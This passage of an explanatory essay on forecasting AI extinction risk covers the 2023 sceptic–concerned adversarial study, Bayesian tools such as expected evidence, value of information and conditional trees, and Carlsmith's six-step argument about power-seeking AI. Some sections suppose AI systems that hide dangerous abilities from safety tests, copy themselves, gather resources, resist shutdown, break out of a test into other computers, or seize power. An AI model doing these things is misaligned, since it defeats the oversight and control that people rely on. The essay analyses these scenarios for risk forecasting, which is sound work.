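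More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. They cover investment in computing research, employment in rich countries, pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on them. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, and whether those people hold unusual views about 2100. They will also bear more directly on the dispute than test scores do, because they include some of AI's effects on the economy.

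One of the questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about the dangers of advanced AI, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence that they are the better forecasters.

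## Looking for observations that would change your mind

A forecasting record tests a person's judgement on other questions. People can also test their estimate of extinction risk by writing down what they might observe over the next few years and how each observation would change that estimate. If they would take every possible event as support for what they already think, they can't learn from events.

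### Why you can't expect to move in one direction

The probability you give something today must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to give it after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. This rule, conservation of expected evidence, follows from the basic laws of probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the observation, and P(H | E) is the probability you would give the hypothesis after making the observation.

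Suppose there is a 50% chance that you left your keys in the car. If they are there, a quick search has an 80% chance of finding them. So you have a 40% chance of finding them and becoming certain. You have a 60% chance of not finding them, in which case the probability that they are in the car falls to 17%. The average is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 17%, which is 50% again.

If an observation would raise your estimate of extinction risk, its absence must lower it. The shifts can differ in size, since a rare observation can raise your estimate a lot while its absence lowers it only a little. But if you expect your estimate to rise on average, you should raise it now.

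Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic in the 2023 study who noticed that their own forecast broke this rule. The sceptic had put the risk at one in 100 million, but then guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. If such events raised the estimate tenfold and it otherwise stayed the same, the average of the sceptic's possible future estimates would be 5.5 times the present one. The sceptic concluded that the forecast was probably too low and decided to raise it tenfold.

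The rule also means that people with low estimates should think a large increase is unlikely. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. So a sceptic who expects to remain a sceptic may be consistent, but should still be able to say which unlikely events would change their mind.

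### When good behaviour is suspicious

Some people who worry about AI treat a system's good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something. Whether this is justified depends on how often dangerous systems would behave well compared with harmless ones.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has dangerous goals, and you give it a safety test. The table shows your estimate after the test under three assumptions about how the test works.

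| Chance of passing | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous 70%, harmless 95% | 15.6% | 60% |
| Dangerous 95%, harmless 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Dangerous 99%, harmless 95% | 20.7% | 4.8% |

In the top row, the test catches some dangerous systems, so a pass is mildly reassuring. In the middle row, dangerous systems recognise the test and behave as well as harmless ones, so neither a pass nor a fail is evidence of danger or safety. In the bottom row, harmless systems sometimes make clumsy mistakes that dangerous ones avoid. This is the only row in which a pass is a reason for more suspicion, and a fail is then strongly reassuring. No row makes both results alarming, so someone who would be alarmed whichever way the test went has broken the rule.

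One concerned participant in the 2023 study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, held a view like the one in the bottom row. Ume put the risk of catastrophe at 60%, but would have lowered it to 3% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Ume reasoned that a hostile system clever enough to do these things would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them to testers would probably be safe.

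This is consistent if Ume would also lower the estimate should the finding appear, though it may sound like an excuse for believing in danger whatever happens. Ume gave the finding only a 6% chance, so its absence should raise the estimate to just under 64%. Ume will probably learn little, because the outcome Ume thought 94% likely would move the estimate by less than four percentage points.

### When a new capability can be dismissed

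When an AI does something people had thought would be very hard, sceptics have a matching habit of replying that this was never the ability that mattered.

Sceptics can fairly dismiss an AI achievement if they said beforehand that it would make little difference to their estimate of extinction risk. In 2023, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% whether or not AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of error-free code by 2030. The median was also 0.12% if AI solved one of several famous open problems in mathematics, and 0.10% if it did not. But people who used to cite AI's weakness at mathematics or programming as evidence of safety would be changing their standards if they dismissed its success in the same field.

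Sometimes the way a system succeeds at a task shows that the task needed less general ability than people thought. For example, a program might play superb chess and be unable to do anything else. It's reasonable to treat such a success as weaker evidence of general ability, provided the reason is how the program works rather than the fact that it succeeded.

Dismissing many small pieces of evidence one at a time can add up to a large mistake. If each of ten independent achievements is 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, each is weak evidence on its own, but together they multiply the odds of danger by about 6.

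### What happened when both camps looked for such observations

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence should change each side's view. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. For the concerned side, the organisers chose people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

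Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays arguing that AI is dangerous and questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view, and together they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

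The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but even these small changes overstate how much the debate persuaded people. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Another concerned participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than expected. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

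The participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned participants had mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several changed their estimates because policymakers had started taking notice.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups still disagreed.

**They had misunderstood each other.** At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Each group's summary of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side had written for itself. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group's summary had no heading for one of the sceptics' main points, that 2100 is too soon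 for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone, although some individuals mentioned delays in putting AI to use.

Stating an opponent's case was therefore a more useful test than a simple pass would suggest, because each omission concerned something central to the dispute. The study calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers never asked participants whether the other group had understood them. In a stricter test, each person would revise their summary until the opponent accepted it.

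**The two groups expected different things by 2030, but this explained little of the gap.** On one early version of the question about dangerous abilities, for example, the concerned gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 1%. But no single question about events up to 2030 accounted for more than roughly 5% to 10% of the typical disagreement about 2100.

**They expected different things later on.** The evidence for this explanation was much stronger. Participants gave the chance that AI would first cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being in each of several periods:

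| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row shows the near-agreement over a thousand years, 40% against 30% for a bad outcome. The sceptics' three other figures add up to almost 40% because medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent with one another.

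The two groups had different bad outcomes in mind, at least for this century. The concerned gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, for example through a surveillance state, while the concerned gave 2%.

The concerned and the sceptics had different views of the world in general. The concerned put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A reader of the institute's announcement asked whether the concerned also trust such arguments about other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study didn't test this.

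Rosenberg and colleagues found that people trust their own side. The concerned group's median estimate would be 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and 32% if they did not. The median sceptic would stay at 0.10% either way. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated these changes as signs that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than as opinions to copy. That is sensible if the trusted group is reliable, but it also means that both camps can wait for their own experts to change their minds without learning anything.

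The working paper *Why They Disagree* analyses debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Observations can't settle all of these. Testing a model can answer the factual question of whether it can copy itself. It tells us less about the causal question of whether that ability would lead to catastrophe, and nothing about the moral question of whether it would be bad for AI to peacefully replace humans.

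### How to measure what a question would teach you

The 2023 participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four others. To compare these questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a person expects learning the answer to improve their forecast of catastrophe.

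Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The calculation uses the logarithmic score:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D(q, p) is how much your expected score would improve if you forecast q instead of p, assuming q is the right probability.

In the study's invented example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Conservation of expected evidence means her estimate must fall to 15.7% if this doesn't happen. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall. Weighting these by their probabilities, 35% and 65%, gives an average of 0.0045.

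That number is hard to interpret without comparing it with the most she could learn. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217. Her question is worth about 2% of that, which is similar to the better questions for the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues selected each person's best question, the median was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

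An alarming event can have little value of information if it is very unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But the sceptics gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much by waiting for them. Some popular topics had no value of information for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI before release.

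These calculations assume that people can predict how they would react, and the answers to the disasters question give reason to doubt that. Concerned participants' median estimate after two such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The one-hour figure is lower than their estimate without any disasters. One participant would have gone to 90% and another to 6%. Each group had only 11 people, so most of the rankings could also have come out differently with other participants.

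### Whether an answer would bring two people together

A question can be informative to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they learn the answer.

In the study's worked example, Blake is a sceptic and Yael is concerned. The question is whether evaluators will find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

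| | Now | If they find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of the risk | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement on the study's scale | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

The bottom row adds two expected gains in logarithmic score. The first is what Blake would gain by adopting Yael's estimate if Yael were right, and the second is what Yael would gain by adopting Blake's if Blake were right. The sum equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds.

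The next step is to estimate how likely the finding is. Blake gives it 15% and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 22%. Weighting 0.696 by 22% and 0.401 by 78% gives about 0.467, so their disagreement should shrink by roughly 5%. The study's figure is 5.35%, which it converts to 1.2 percentage points. Weighting the gaps directly gives a fall of only about one point. Either way, this was one of the best cruxes anyone found.

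If the evaluators found something, Yael and the other person would both become more worried, and the gap between their estimates would widen in percentage points. But the evaluators will more likely find nothing, which would make Yael less worried, so the disagreement shrinks on average.

Even that small gain depends on Yael being wrong about how likely the finding is. If Yael's 31.5% is right, Yael's future estimate will on average equal the present one, and the average gap between Yael and Blake will also be the same as it is now. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points on average. If two people agree about how likely each answer to a question is, and only one of them would change their estimate in response, the answer can't be expected to narrow their disagreement.

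Answers can also push people apart. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if prominent safety researchers became much less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a billion, would keep the same estimate either way, and sees only a 1% chance that the researchers will become much less worried. By the study's estimate, the gap between Riley and Claire would grow from 30 points to about 33.

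People may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent thought economically powerful AI would probably also be dangerous, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 60% if such growth happened and 13.9% if it did not. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful systems, and would put the probability at 1% with it and 19.8% without it. If they hadn't written down their interpretations beforehand, each could have claimed afterwards to have been proved right.

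### The leading crux in 2026

The question that Blake and Yael considered would bring the most agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its quick and longer versions together. The next best question came top for only seven. It is therefore worth checking exactly what a "yes" requires. By the end of 2030, METR, which participants knew as ARC Evals, or a project with similar aims must conclude that the most advanced models can:

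- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help
- obtain for themselves the resources they need to run and make copies
- resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The evidence must come from the real world or from tests that closely imitate it. Each evaluator applies its own standards, and if evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

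Readers should compare evaluations and incidents from 2025 and 2026 with this wording rather than judge them by how alarming they are. METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete don't meet its conditions, because they don't directly test any of the three abilities. A model that resists shutdown in an artificial lab exercise may not meet any of the conditions either, if the exercise is too unlike real use. A model that copies itself to another computer when told to is evidence of the first ability, but not necessarily of the others.

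An incident in which AI agents leave a test and break into another organisation's computers would come closer to meeting the crux. It would happen in the real world, and the agents might steal passwords or computing power. But if staff found and stopped them, the incident would not show that the agents could resist shutdown. An evaluator would also have to conclude that the agents had all three abilities, not merely describe what happened. Results like these therefore don't meet the crux, even if several together make a "yes" by 2030 more likely.

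A "yes" would also be weaker evidence for some people than its prominence suggests. It would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by only about 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1. But the probability given by Kim, another sceptic, would rise from 0.02% to 5%, which multiplies the odds by more than 260. Kim thought that an AI able to spread like a computer virus would be a real danger for the rest of the century, and put the chance of a "yes" at only 0.1%.

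Several sceptics had said beforehand why a "yes" might not change their minds. James pointed out that a model could only just have the three abilities, and that having them doesn't mean it would use them to harm anyone. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to report that a model had technically met the conditions.

Stating these doubts in advance is legitimate, but they also affect what a "no" means. Suppose eager evaluators would report the abilities in 95% of dangerous worlds and 60% of safe ones. A "yes" would multiply the odds of danger by only about 1.6, while a "no" would divide them by 8. So people who think evaluators are too ready to report the abilities should find a "no" especially reassuring, and concerned people who accept that the evaluators are eager should be reassured by it too.

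### Conditional trees

No single question did much to narrow the gap, but the answers to several questions together might. The 2023 participants gave no estimates for combinations of events. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute used AI experts' forecasts to build conditional trees, which show how estimates would change as a series of questions is answered.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and draws this tree:

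| Evaluators find dangerous abilities by 2030? | What happens next | Chance of this path | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (25%) | Researchers learn to control such systems | 12.5% | 20% |
| Yes (25%) | They do not | 12.5% | 50% |
| No (75%) | AI progress slows | 37.5% | 10% |
| No (75%) | It does not | 37.5% | 20% |

If you multiply each risk by the chance of its path and add the results, you get 20%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. If the total had been 35%, either the original estimate or something in the tree would have to change. Rosenberg and colleagues checked the answers to their simpler questions for this kind of error. They dropped six of 647 sets of forecasts because the answers still contradicted one another after participants had a chance to revise them.

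Two people can then compare trees. If they give similar risks at the end of each path but different chances of reaching it, later events can bring their estimates closer. If a sceptic still gives a risk of 0.5% on the path where the concerned person gives 50%, they disagree about something the tree leaves out. They can add another question there, but ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths, too many for anyone to think carefully about each.

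### Betting on the outcome

A bet gives people a reason to state what they really believe and to agree on what would settle the disagreement. But someone who bets on human extinction can't collect the money if they win. The sceptic therefore has to pay first, and the other person repays a larger sum if humanity survives.

In 2017, Caplan, the economist whose cautious predictions scored well, made a bet like this with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 up front. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

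The bet reveals less about their beliefs than it seems to. If money could earn 2% a year above inflation, the promised $200 was worth about $155 when they made the bet. Yudkowsky's side was then a good deal only for someone who put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%. A very worried person who put it at 20% should have preferred Caplan's side. The bet also worked like a 13-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% above inflation. Someone who was paying more than that on a credit card could have taken his side without believing in doom at all. Caplan had to trust that Yudkowsky would still be willing and able to pay.

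Bets on cruxes avoid most of these problems, because both people should still be alive when the bet is settled. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Suppose the sceptic agrees to pay the concerned person $90 if evaluators find the abilities by then, and the concerned person agrees to pay the sceptic $10 if evaluators don't. By their own estimates, the concerned person expects to gain $15 and the sceptic $9, so both should want to bet.

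Such a bet would show who had judged the evaluation better, but it would settle little about the catastrophe. If Blake and Yael made the bet, their probabilities of catastrophe would still differ by about 19 percentage points after a "no" and 30 after a "yes".

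## Checking an estimate built from many uncertain steps

A conditional tree spreads an estimate over several paths. Many people arrive at their estimate in the first place by following one path to catastrophe and multiplying the chances of the steps along it. If your train has an 80% chance of reaching the airport on time, and you have a 90% chance of catching your flight if it does, the chance that both happen is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Longer chains follow the same rule:

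P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

### Six steps to losing control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses six steps to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith had in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked reviewers to assess the argument and give their own figures. The reviewers included Garfinkel, the critic of Yudkowsky's forecasting record. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

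| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Superforecasters (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 25% |
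| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. A modest change of mind is enough to do that. Raising the two rows where he has 40% to 57% would have doubled his total.

Small differences at each step can change the total a lot because the probabilities are multiplied together. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. Few people could say whether a claim about the 2060s deserves 80% or 90%, yet using 90% instead of 80% at all six steps doubles the total. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable for each step, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and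 on which considerations he had in mind.

Splitting up the estimate does show where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three rows a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% against 25%). Their main doubt is whether power-seeking AI would do enormous damage and go on to defeat everyone, so learning that AI is advancing quickly should do little to bring them closer to his estimate.

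One very low figure can make the whole estimate very low. A reader commenting on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reported that the philosopher David Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, or one in five million. His six steps would have to average less than 8% each to produce that total. Another reader suggested more caution about very low figures for single steps than about very high ones. This is good advice, because changing a step from 99% to 99.9% hardly affects the total, but changing it from 1% to 0.1% divides the total by ten.

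### Asking how humanity would survive

Someone who doubts Carlsmith's argument only has to find one weak step. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the task around by asking what would save humanity. They describe four possibilities:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
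- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if it gets through all four. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first protection fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They calculate it for five imaginary people:

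| Chance that each protection works if the earlier ones fail | Barriers | Ban | Goals | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

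The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper gives this number as the ratio of their chances of survival, but that ratio is only about three. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that even someone who is 80% sure that barriers or a ban will hold must also believe there is a 75% chance that goals or oversight will save us if those fail, to keep the risk down to 5%.

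Both camps can work backwards from their own figures. A risk of 20% requires each protection to have only about a 33% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, while a risk of 0.12% requires about 81%. The median sceptic in the 2023 study also gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If that means barriers have only a 10% chance of holding, the other three protections need about 89% each. A sceptic could reply that AI could outthink people without being able to destroy them, but then most of the sceptic's confidence depends on that difference, and they should be able to defend it.

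The paper's figures aren't directly comparable with forecasts for 2100, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and their definition of destruction includes a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their case against oversight depends heavily on this long period. Every safety measure relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and AI will sometimes gain new abilities before there are measures to control them, so small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years but only about 7% over 75.

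Their list could also be longer. They mention that rival AI systems might hold each other in check, or that people might merge with AI. Adding a fifth protection with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the last column of the table.

### Where the unlisted futures go

Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. ask opposite questions but make the same kind of calculation. Both count a future as catastrophic only if several specific things all go wrong, and count every other future as safe.

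In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that Carlsmith's steps may push people towards low estimates because they treat the problem as avoiding a catastrophe. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this with the complaint of another reviewer, Nate Soares, that it might be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

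On that view, safety is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If there are six and each has a 90% chance, the chance of safety is 53% and the chance of disaster is 47%. Someone who considers 90% a cautious figure for each step towards disaster may also use it for each step towards safety, and so get a high risk either way. Someone who tends to give each step 60% gets a risk of 5% from a list of six things that must go wrong and 95% from a list of six things that must go right.

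You can see how much your own answer depends on this choice by building the estimate both ways:

1. List what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and multiply the chances.
2. On a separate page, list what would have to go right for humanity to be safe by then, and multiply those.
3. Add the two totals. Whatever is missing from 100% belongs to futures that are on neither list.
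4. Describe some of those futures and decide how many of them end badly.

Suppose you give the steps towards catastrophe probabilities of 70%, 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 7%. You think safety requires that researchers learn to give AI harmless goals (60%), that every leading company uses their methods (70%) and that nobody steals or misuses the systems (80%), which multiply to 34%. The remaining 59% covers outcomes that neither list describes. Your estimate of the risk could be anywhere from 7% to 66%, depending on how much of that 59% you count as catastrophe.

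Some of these futures may be safe, such as one in which a careless company releases an AI with bad goals but the system is too weak to do much harm. Others may be catastrophes, such as one in which a government uses obedient AI to start a war that nobody survives. If you decide that a quarter of the 59% ends badly, your estimate becomes about 22%.

Restating a risk estimate as the chance that the disaster won't happen can show whether your answer depends on how the question is worded. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noticed that Carlsmith's 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very high to the reader. Someone who accepts the 5% but finds the 95% too confident hasn't settled on an estimate. The restatement isn't an argument for a higher risk, since people are rightly more than 95% confident that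 many particular disasters won't happen.

### Detailed stories and long chains

A story with more details often sounds more likely, although adding details can't make it more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. "An AI escapes from a laboratory, hides in rented computers, pays a biologist to make a virus and kills everyone" can't be more probable than "an AI kills everyone", because the shorter claim is true whenever the longer one is. Reassuring stories have the same problem. "A small accident frightens governments, they sign a treaty and AI development slows down" can't be more probable than "AI development slows down".

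You can test yourself by writing down a probability for the outcome alone before you read or imagine a story about how it happens. You can then remove the story's details one at a time and estimate the probability of what remains. That probability should rise or stay the same each time. If it falls, you found the story more convincing because of its details. A story can still be a good reason to raise your estimate for the outcome alone if it shows you a route you had overlooked, but not if it only makes a familiar route easier to picture.

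Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce the opposite error, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith lists three ways an estimate like his can go wrong. When people estimate a later step, they may fail to properly imagine that the earlier ones have happened. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every added step lowers the total. And the conclusion may be true even if some of the steps are false.

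Suppose a friend is running a marathon, and you don't know whether she has trained. If she has, she has a 99% chance of completing each of six stretches, and if she hasn't, 60%. You think the two cases are equally likely, so her chance of completing the first stretch is about 80%. Using that figure for all six gives her a 25% chance of finishing, but averaging her chances of finishing in the two cases gives 49%. The first estimate is too low because a runner who has completed five stretches has almost certainly trained, so her chance of completing the sixth is much higher than 80%.

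The steps to an AI catastrophe may be connected in a similar way. If power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety tests have failed, companies have taken large risks and governments haven't stopped them. These failures make it more likely that the damage will keep growing. But an earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a disaster that large might frighten governments into action they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

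A forecaster can test for poor conditioning by writing a short news report from a world in which all the earlier steps have happened, including what they reveal about companies, governments and the technology. The forecaster then estimates the next step as someone living in that world. To test whether the result depends on the number of steps, the forecaster can make a new estimate with only two or three, preferably some days later. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. He admits that this was a limited check because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the versions agree.

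The superforecasters' answers illustrate this better. Their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their overall figure for the same argument was 1%. When Good Judgment asked a simpler pair of questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The later date explains some of the increase, and the use of medians may explain some too. Still, reporting 0.2% as the group's estimate would have made them look much less worried than they were.

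Finally, a disaster could happen even if one of the steps is false. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, and systems that can't plan very well might still cause a disaster. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to cover power-seeking disasters that don't fit his steps. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI against one another, so his total doesn't cover all the danger from AI.

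Using fewer steps doesn't guarantee a better estimate. As Carlsmith notes, a short argument can hide how many things have to be true. "AI will become powerful, and then it will destroy us" has only two parts, but most of the dispute is about the second.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even a well-built estimate assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a correction for the chance that it isn't:

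P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

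A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is an optimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. The yield was equivalent to 15 million tonnes, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

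Their main example is RHIC, an American particle collider. Some people feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that particles from space have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each of its roughly 30 steps had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

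RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

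The same problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create dangerous black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as a final estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept at most a thousand expected deaths from the machine. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit, and they knew of no good basis for a figure that low.

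Applied to AI, the correction can change estimates at both ends:

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 73% |

The low estimates depend almost entirely on the risk you would expect if the argument failed. Lowering that guess from 10% to 1% cuts the final estimate to a fifth of what it was. You can choose the guess fairly by imagining that you had never heard the argument and asking what risk you would expect from everything else you know. A sceptic who would still say 0.12%, or a concerned person who would still say 90%, has no reason to change.

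It also helps to check whether your figure already allows for error. The one-in-a-billion figure in the example depends on the calculation being right, whereas a forecaster's 0.12% may already include a guess that the usual arguments are wrong. If it does, correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

Some people fear that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be kept, the overall estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

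### Whether to distrust long theoretical arguments

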